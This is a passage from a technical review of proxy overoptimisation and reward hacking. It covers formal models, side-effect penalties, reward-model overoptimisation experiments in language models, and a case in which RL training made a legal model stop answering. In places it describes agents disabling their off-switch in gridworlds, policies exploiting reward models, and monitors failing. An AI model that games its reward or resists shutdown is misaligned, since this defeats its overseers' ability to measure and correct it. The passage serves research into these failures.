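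This second objection bears more on where the theorem applies than on whether its reasoning is sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when losses can grow without limit, which requires a utility that can fall without limit. Most people who worry about a proxy only want to know whether optimising it will leave them worse off than they are now.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that address the modest question more directly. Minimal Balance requires at least one unmentioned attribute to be above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximises utility. Optimising the proxy drives all unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds, so when the condition holds, it cannot end at such a state. This is a mild failure, since both of Neth's starting points satisfy the condition, including (2, 2), from which optimisation helps.

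Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is now above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The first theorem then implies that optimisation ends in a loss. In Neth's example the condition holds at (3, 3), since no feasible state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). It requires less of the utility function than compactness does, because it depends only on how the function ranks states, so the version with a floor satisfies it too.

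Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but a loss can occur without it. The recommender's utility starts at 16 and falls to 14.1, with both well-being and diversity at zero. If only one of them is at zero and the other three attributes are at 5.77, utility is 17.3, higher than at the start, so the loss comes from driving both to zero. A weaker condition, that every state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their minimum is worse than the present, would also cover this case.

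The model's condition nearly assumes its conclusion, so the model's relevance depends largely on whether real situations meet that condition. *Constructing Goodhart* gives a reason to expect that many do, using the example of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it made. A mould of random size would be as likely to make nails too big as too small, and if they were uselessly big, a smaller mould would give more and better nails. But real factories have usually already made the changes that nobody objects to, leaving trade-offs between number, size and strength. Making more nails then means making worse ones. This may still help at first if the factory was making too few, but eventually the loss in quality outweighs the gain in number.

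The same reasoning helps explain why a proxy looks good at first. While there are spare resources, the system can raise one attribute without lowering another, as in the first two rows of the recommender table. The designers see the proxy and utility rise together, and the conflict appears only when the spare resources run out.

Neth also defines two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus that of the final state, about 5.9 for the recommender. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus that of the final state, about 1.9. If the designers could find and optimise the true objective while giving up less than 5.9 in utility, that would be better than optimising the proxy to the end. All these results concern the final state, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the harm begins, which depends on the route.

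### When the agent partly shares the designer's aims

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system responds only to its proxy. A trained AI model may also have learned some of what its designers want. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model of performance pay to allow for this. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of those dimensions.

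Each dimension has a true weight *w*, and each evaluated dimension also has a reward weight *r*. A number *g* between 0 and 1, which Wang and Huang call the alignment gap, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if the weights were

evaluated dimension: g·r + (1 − g)·w

unevaluated dimension: (1 − g)·w

Every unevaluated dimension loses the same fraction of its true weight, while every evaluated one loses a smaller fraction or gains weight, so the agent shifts effort towards the evaluated dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that the unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than the best allocation would give them, and generally get less. They also prove that overall quality is below the best achievable with the same budget.

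The recommender fits this model exactly if each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it and the effort budget is 100. All the weights here are 1. With *g* at 0.5, the outcome is about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2) and utility is 19.0, so a large bias in effort lowers utility to only 5 percent below the best possible. With *g* at 0.9, the unevaluated attributes drop to 0.7 each and utility to 15.5. As *g* approaches 1, the outcome approaches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's end point, where both unevaluated attributes are zero. Utility falls below the starting value of 16 only if *g* is above 6/7.

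Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that no training method can remove. In their model, this means a shortfall from the best allocation. The shortfall may be small, and it can remain even when the allocation is much better than today's. They note that it shrinks if effort on an evaluated dimension improves an unevaluated one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

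Wang and Huang offer a way to predict where the distortion will occur. The distortion index of a dimension is the weight on which the agent acts divided by the true weight. Developers could estimate it before release by examining how the reward model's score responds to each dimension. If the reward model overvalues pleasing the user compared with accuracy, for instance, the index for pleasing the user will be high and the agent will tend to flatter. Effort depends on how the index compares across dimensions, so Wang and Huang are not quite right to treat 1 as the line between too much effort and too little. In the recommender, revenue and engagement have an index of exactly 1 and still get more effort than the best allocation would give them.

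Wang and Huang's second result is about agents that use tools. If a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact in ways that matter, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools have 45 pairs, so if each tool and each pair adds one dimension, there are 55 dimensions. A hundred tools give 5,050. A developer who evaluates five dimensions per tool covers 91 percent of the dimensions with ten tools and 10 percent with a hundred. Coverage shrinks towards zero unless evaluation effort also grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang infer that distortion must grow too, but that depends on how much the extra dimensions matter, which their first result does not establish.

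An evaluator could instead judge the whole outcome at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the evaluator is. This seems mistaken, because a single score equal to the true objective would give the agent the right incentive on every dimension. The difficulty is building a score that responds to everything that matters, and to the right degree.

### Penalising side effects

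Overoptimisation could not happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if the system left every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The designer could then set the proxy equal to utility with those attributes fixed at their present values, so any gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in utility. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being would each stay at 6, revenue and engagement would each rise to 3.74, and utility would reach 19.5, not far below the maximum. But the system would have to hold attributes constant even though nobody had listed them for it.

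Side-effect penalties are an attempt to do this in a general way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward a penalty for how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The weight β has to discourage needless damage without preventing the task. For example, it should lead an agent to walk round a vase when crossing a room, but still allow it to break eggs when making an omelette.

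Their measure of deviation is relative reachability. A state's reachability is high if the agent could get to it in a few steps, and zero if the agent can never get there again. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline. It therefore grows with the amount of damage, whereas a simpler penalty that measures only how easily the agent could return to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

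The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop any irreversible change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid, where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

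Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, also replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could collect under it, with later rewards counting for less, after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is

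penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

summed over the auxiliary reward functions and then scaled. Breaking expensive equipment changes how well the agent could pursue many different goals, so it gets a large penalty even if no auxiliary reward mentions the equipment. If the unknown true objective resembles the random ones in this respect, the penalty protects it too.

The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases, to discourage the agent from resisting correction. An agent about to be shut down could do more for almost any goal by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. If shutdown is two steps away, however, doing nothing for one step barely reduces the agent's ability, because it can still disable the switch at the next, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is small. With the discount rate used in the experiments,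 that penalty would be 1, compared with 250 if the alternative were shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore used a model of the environment to look several steps ahead.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using random auxiliary rewards. With the look-ahead, the agent avoided the side effect in all five. In one gridworld, where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent this. The original form of relative reachability failed in two gridworlds. The agent disabled its off-switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass with their baseline and a penalty on increases. Krakovna and colleagues later found that the new baseline stopped the agent from putting the vase back.

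Gridworlds make the incentives easy to see, but they are tiny, and exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of much larger random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With only one random auxiliary reward, the agent finished its task and avoided many, but not all, side effects.

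Both methods assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car would add no penalty. Designers must also choose the penalty's strength. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, too weak a penalty allowed side effects, and above a certain strength the agent never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes adjusting the strength during use, raising it after each observed violation and lowering it after safe actions. This requires somebody to recognise violations.

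A more basic limit is that the penalties measure the agent's power to reach states or achieve goals, which is itself a proxy for leaving alone the attributes the objective omits. For example, a recommender could slowly damage community well-being without much change in its own ability to pursue randomly chosen goals.

Penalties can also target a known harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that did favours for one another, and some of these favours risked harming a team that was not present. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the risky ones from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. The experimenters knew which harm to penalise, so the result is weak evidence about harms that nobody has thought of.

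### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might destroy most of the community's well-being for slightly more revenue before anyone can react. The only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. They therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to raise the proxy.

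The designer can then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most utility per unit of resource used. Near the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy also increases utility. In the recommender, an attribute at level *x* has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start that is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two, so revenue and engagement were the right attributes to optimise until the system reached (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal.

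Combining this with the first remedy gives a stronger result. At each revision, the designer chooses the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the others constant. If utility has diminishing returns (or constant ones) and costs do not grow more slowly as attributes rise, the process converges to the best feasible state. The recommender gets there in four revisions, if the system finishes with each pair before the next one:

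| Pair optimised | Resulting state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Each proxy mentions only two attributes, but over the four rounds the designer uses all of them. Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. Different attributes matter in different states, so the designer must in principle be able to measure every one. The designer must also know the true utility function to calculate sensitivities. A designer with that much information might not need a proxy. Holding unmentioned attributes constant also seems difficult or impossible if nobody can measure them. Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the result under compactness,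 which excludes utilities with a floor.

How much Neth's objection matters depends on why the proxy was incomplete. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can see the whole state of the world but can write only a limited number of attributes into an objective at one time. Revising the objective helps with that limit. For example, a company might survey its users' well-being twice a year even though it could not build the survey into a ranking that changes every second. If nobody can measure well-being at all, revision cannot add it to the proxy, and Neth's objection is decisive. Neth accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure.

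The guarantee also requires the system to move slowly enough to stay in the region where the current proxy works until people next revise the proxy, and not to interfere with their ability to revise it.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if the true objective starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to tell whether things are improving, without measuring utility or sensitivities. Neth compares this to early stopping in reinforcement learning. The British government did something similar in 1980, when it cut interest rates instead of chasing its money-supply target.

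This method may not find the best state, and if utility falls from the outset it may not find any improvement. The recommender is a favourable case because utility changes very slowly near its peak. Between (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) and (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the proxy rises by half while utility stays between 19.5 and 20. An observer could easily miss the turning point but would lose little by doing so. Somebody who noticed only after utility had dropped a full point would stop at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with utility still 3 points above its starting value. Waiting much longer would lose much more utility, because the decline gets steeper towards the end.

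Neth sees several problems with this remedy too. A complex objective may depend on things that people cannot measure, so they may not know whether it is improving or declining. The harm may also be delayed. A community might take years to show the effects of what its members were reading, and the system could reach its end point in the meantime. Even a visible decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster or hostile outsiders, and then stopping could remove something that was helping. Institutions may also have legal reasons to continue with a failing proxy. With AI, the remedy works only if the system lets people switch it off. Neth considers this hard to achieve, but arguably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.

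## Language models trained against a learned reward

Neth's advice to stop optimising when the true objective starts to fall works only if someone can detect the fall. Language models are convenient for studying this because researchers can raise the optimisation pressure in small steps and compare the proxy with a better measure at each step. The proxy is the reward model's score, and the constraint is that answers stay close to the reward model's training data.

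### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, and it requires no further training of the language model. The language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than the reinforcement-learning version, perhaps partly because the 64 attempts together visited many more websites.

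The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy has a simple formula. Suppose no two answers get the same score, and let *u* be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of *n* draws lands below *u* only if all of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at *u* is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the number of times likelier that best-of-n makes an answer of that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns:

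KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For a single draw, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of *n* draws has the smallest of *n* such values, and the smallest averages 1/n. The average of ln u is therefore −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 4 answers moves the output distribution about 0.6 nats from the base policy, and choosing the best of 64 moves it about 3.2. OpenAI reports that in early settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have to choose from about 60,000 answers to get that far.

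Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and not always equal to it. In Gans's three-output example, the divergence never exceeds 3.9 nats, however large *n* gets. The formula is close to the true divergence when each answer's probability is much smaller than 1/*n*, as is usual for long answers.

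### A reward model in place of people

Finding where the true objective peaks takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

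The gold score rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the results well, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence and *R* for the gain in gold score over the base policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

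The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats.

| Answers drawn, *n* | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 0.00 |

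Drawing 16 answers captures most of the available gain, but by 60,000 draws a third of the peak gain has been lost. Losing the whole gain would take so many draws that the computation required would stop nearly anyone from getting that far. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it changes the policy itself and each step builds on the last.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, this corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Reinforcement learning at 10 nats and choosing the best of 60,000 answers are the same distance from the base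 policy, but they can differ in how much they improve or damage the gold score, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models did better, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

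Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only these two sizes, and considered neither policy capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They expected that their curves might not hold for models that could.

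Gao and colleagues also connected the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. Under bell-curve assumptions, regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall, so they attribute the decline mostly to extremal error. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

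The same decline occurs in direct alignment algorithms, newer methods that train the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with the language model GPT-4 as judge. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

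### The gold standard is also a model

The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody asked people whether the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Under a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets in water, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, although most people would prefer the sponge.

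The experiment measures how far a small reward model's scores diverge from a larger one's. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure the gap between the larger model's scores and what people want. They also warn that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case a flaw shared by both models would not lower the larger model's score. Their curves are good evidence for the shape of overoptimisation, but the position of the peak probably doesn't carry over to a system that people judge.

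### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that the usual remedy, a KL penalty, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the base policy. A heavier penalty made training settle closer to the base policy, so the effect was like stopping early. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

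Early stopping is still useful, and a penalty takes little computation, though developers have to choose its weight without seeing the true objective. The penalty can fail in principle when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some researchers prefer to penalise changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes.

### Ensembles of reward models

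Another approach is to make the proxy harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four of the five models score an answer at 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it at 6. The mean is 2, so under that rule the answer beats one that all five score at 1.5. Under the minimum rule it scores 1 and loses. It also loses when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the variance is 4 and the score falls to 0. The minimum rule guards against a bad answer if just one model scores it low, and the variance penalty does so if the models' scores differ enough.

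Coste and colleagues used a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. The cautious rules for combining scores showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

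Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger to prevent it, which significantly reduced performance. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

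Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. Their reward models, like most, were first trained as general language models (pretraining) and then on preferences (fine-tuning). They varied the random seed at both stages, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. These were nearly interchangeable on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

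An ensemble needs this disagreement. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the base policy 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a much larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90 percent with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. Coste and colleagues used the kind of ensemble that takes less compute, with all five members starting from the same pretrained model.

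Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so no rule for combining their scores could have helped.

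If each reward model's error is a shared part plus an independent part with variance σ², averaging *k* models cuts the independent variance to σ²/k but leaves the shared part unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for whole policies: as the ensemble grows, training converges on the policy that is optimal for the average reward model, including any bias in that average. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models differ enough near their training data for averaging to help, but extrapolate in the same way far from it, and optimisation moves the policy away from that data.

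They used two judges, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and a language model not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with the language model as judge. This is some evidence that the gold-model experiments understate the damage when the gold model is related to the proxy.

### A ceiling for each component

Some developers build a reward from several simpler scores, each meant to capture one aspect of quality. They must then decide how much each score should count, as in the earlier example of the teacher with two tasks. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, argue against fixed weights because each score is a useful guide only up to some threshold, so a policy should raise it to that threshold and no further.

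Moskovitz and colleagues treat training against a reward with several components as a constrained optimisation problem. Each component has a threshold and a weight that changes during training. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for enforcing constraints. For example, coverage keeps a positive weight while a summary's coverage score is below its threshold. Once the score passes the threshold, the weight drops, removing the incentive to add more coverage. The researchers report better evaluation results with this method.

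The thresholds are hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the components shifts them considerably, so developers cannot calibrate each score separately and then combine the results. For a single reward model, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the direct approach of training several policies with no KL penalty, plotting their scores against a gold model, and taking the most conservative turning point. This requires a gold standard and several training runs that are deliberately over-optimised. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a method that searches for the thresholds within one run, but it still needs an evaluation that developers trust more than the components.

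### Fresh labels during training

A reward model can fail when the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Developers can then have people compare the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and continue training the policy. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to revise the proxy as the world changes.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this remedy. Suppose training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, and each round starts afresh on the same curve. The total gain is *k* times the gain from a distance of d/k:

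R = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

Relabelling therefore adds β·d·ln *k*. Without relabelling, the gain at its peak is β·d, so four rounds over the same distance would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. It cannot hold for very large *k*, because the predicted gain grows without limit as *k* increases.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF, each with new labels on answers to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a little remained after the fourth whichever design they used. Training each new reward model on all the data so far was the simplest way to use the labels and worked best. Restarting the policy from the base model each round was reliable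 but limited how far it could be optimised. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

These labels also came from a gold model, which applies the same standard in every round. Human judges get tired and may be less reliable. If a policy has learned to write convincing but wrong answers, judges may prefer those answers in new comparisons, and the next reward model could learn the same mistake.

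Wang and colleagues treat this as one of three causes of reward hacking in their 2026 survey. Under their "proxy compression hypothesis", reducing a rich objective to a single score loses information, optimisation amplifies the resulting errors, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, sometimes in ways that preserve a blind spot. Remedies can be sorted by the cause they address. For example, a KL penalty limits amplification, while relabelling changes how the policy and evaluator adapt. The survey also ranks hacks by what they exploit, from surface features such as length, through faked reasoning and manipulation of the evaluator, to tampering with the tests or tools themselves. Nearly all the experiments with small models concern surface features, so they are weak evidence that the same remedies work on hacks higher in the ranking.

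### Hacking through selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise a system by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with best-of-n and with training the weights. In one production system, an automatic change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

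Wahi argues that comparing how far each of the three methods can move behaviour is not enough to rank training as the most dangerous, because even a small move can cause harm if a serious error lies close to the base policy. A large move may be harmless if the evaluator stays accurate along the way.

The differences matter more for the choice of remedy. Best-of-n can return only answers that the base policy sometimes produces, and capping *n* limits the KL divergence. Capping the number of words changed in a prompt guarantees much less, because one new line can transform a model's behaviour. But people can read a prompt and restore the old version, which is much harder with a change to billions of weights. Wahi's paper presents a framework with a small numerical illustration and does not establish how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

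### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested how a language model would respond to a deliberately bad proxy. Sahoo and Shenk used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted the citations, legal jargon and total words in an answer, and ignored whether the answer was right. It was a hand-written formula, whereas the rewards in the earlier experiments were models trained on preferences.

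After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent, mainly because the model stopped giving a usable "yes" or "no". The share of responses containing one fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. Among the 35 or so questions it still answered, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but that sample is too small to show that its legal ability survived. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

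Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. The proof does not show that the reward favours abstaining over answering. The reward discourages only short answers, since a long response that ends with "yes" earns as much as the same response without it.

The paper also discusses a simpler explanation. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. In the second half of training the average response was about 250 tokens, so many responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer. Responses had to leave room for their conclusion, but this constraint was unstated. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show how much of the abstention was learned.

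Sahoo and Shenk tried several measures for detecting the divergence between proxy and true objective:

- The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between proxy reward and correctness over a moving window. It stayed near zero for most of training and ended at −0.02.
- The Regret Gap is the rise in proxy reward minus a scaled version of the rise in correctness. It ended at about 1.1.
- The Confidence Theater Score rates how lawyerly a response looks. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1.
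- The Citation Plausibility Rate checks whether citations have a believable form. All 12 case names that they extracted after training on the smaller test set passed.

The last two failed as alarms. The Confidence Theater Score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already pushing up, so it soon reached its limit. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor must not share features with the proxy it monitors. A citation can also look right but refer to no real case, and only a search of a legal database would catch that.

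The first two measures are more informative because they compare the proxy with correct answers, but they can be used only when those answers are available. A correlation near zero can be harmless, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, and here it was near zero from early on, so it did not clearly show when training went wrong. The Regret Gap sets its scale during the first tenth of training, on the assumption that proxy and true reward still move together then. In this run, however, accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent by step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose.

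Counting how many responses contained an answer would have caught the failure. This check is much cruder and needs no answer key, but the reward did not include it. Sahoo and Shenk suggest penalising missing answers, asking for the answer first, and stopping the reward for length before responses reach the token limit. They also suggest rewarding correctness, but they estimate that its weight would have to exceed 2 for a bare correct answer to outscore a long response with no answer.

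## When a high score mostly reveals error: thin and heavy tails

Any proxy score equals the true value of an option plus an error:

score = V + X

*V* is how good the option really is, and *X* is whatever the proxy wrongly adds or takes away. A very high score means that *V* is high, *X* is high, or both. Which is most likely depends on how often *V* and *X* take extreme values, and this largely determines whether a KL penalty can protect the true objective.

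### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a firm scores 100 projects and picks the highest. Each score is the project's true value plus an error, and the two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at about 3.5. Because true values and errors have equal spreads, half of that score is error on average, so the winning project's true value averages about 1.8.

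Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the highest of several estimates leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the figure at about 2.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. When the gap is two standard deviations, the firm picks the best of three options 92 percent of the time but still overestimates it by 0.21 on average.

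In the example of 100 projects, the firm was right to pick the highest score but wrong to expect 3.5. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which means combining each score with what the firm knew about projects in general. With normal values and errors, the formula is

corrected value = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (score − m)

where *m* is the average true value, τ² the variance of true values and σ² the variance of the errors. In the example the fraction is one half, which turns 3.5 into 1.8 and removes the expected disappointment.

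If all the errors have the same variance, the correction never changes which project ranks first, but it can when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A project that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has a corrected value of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has a corrected value of 1.6.

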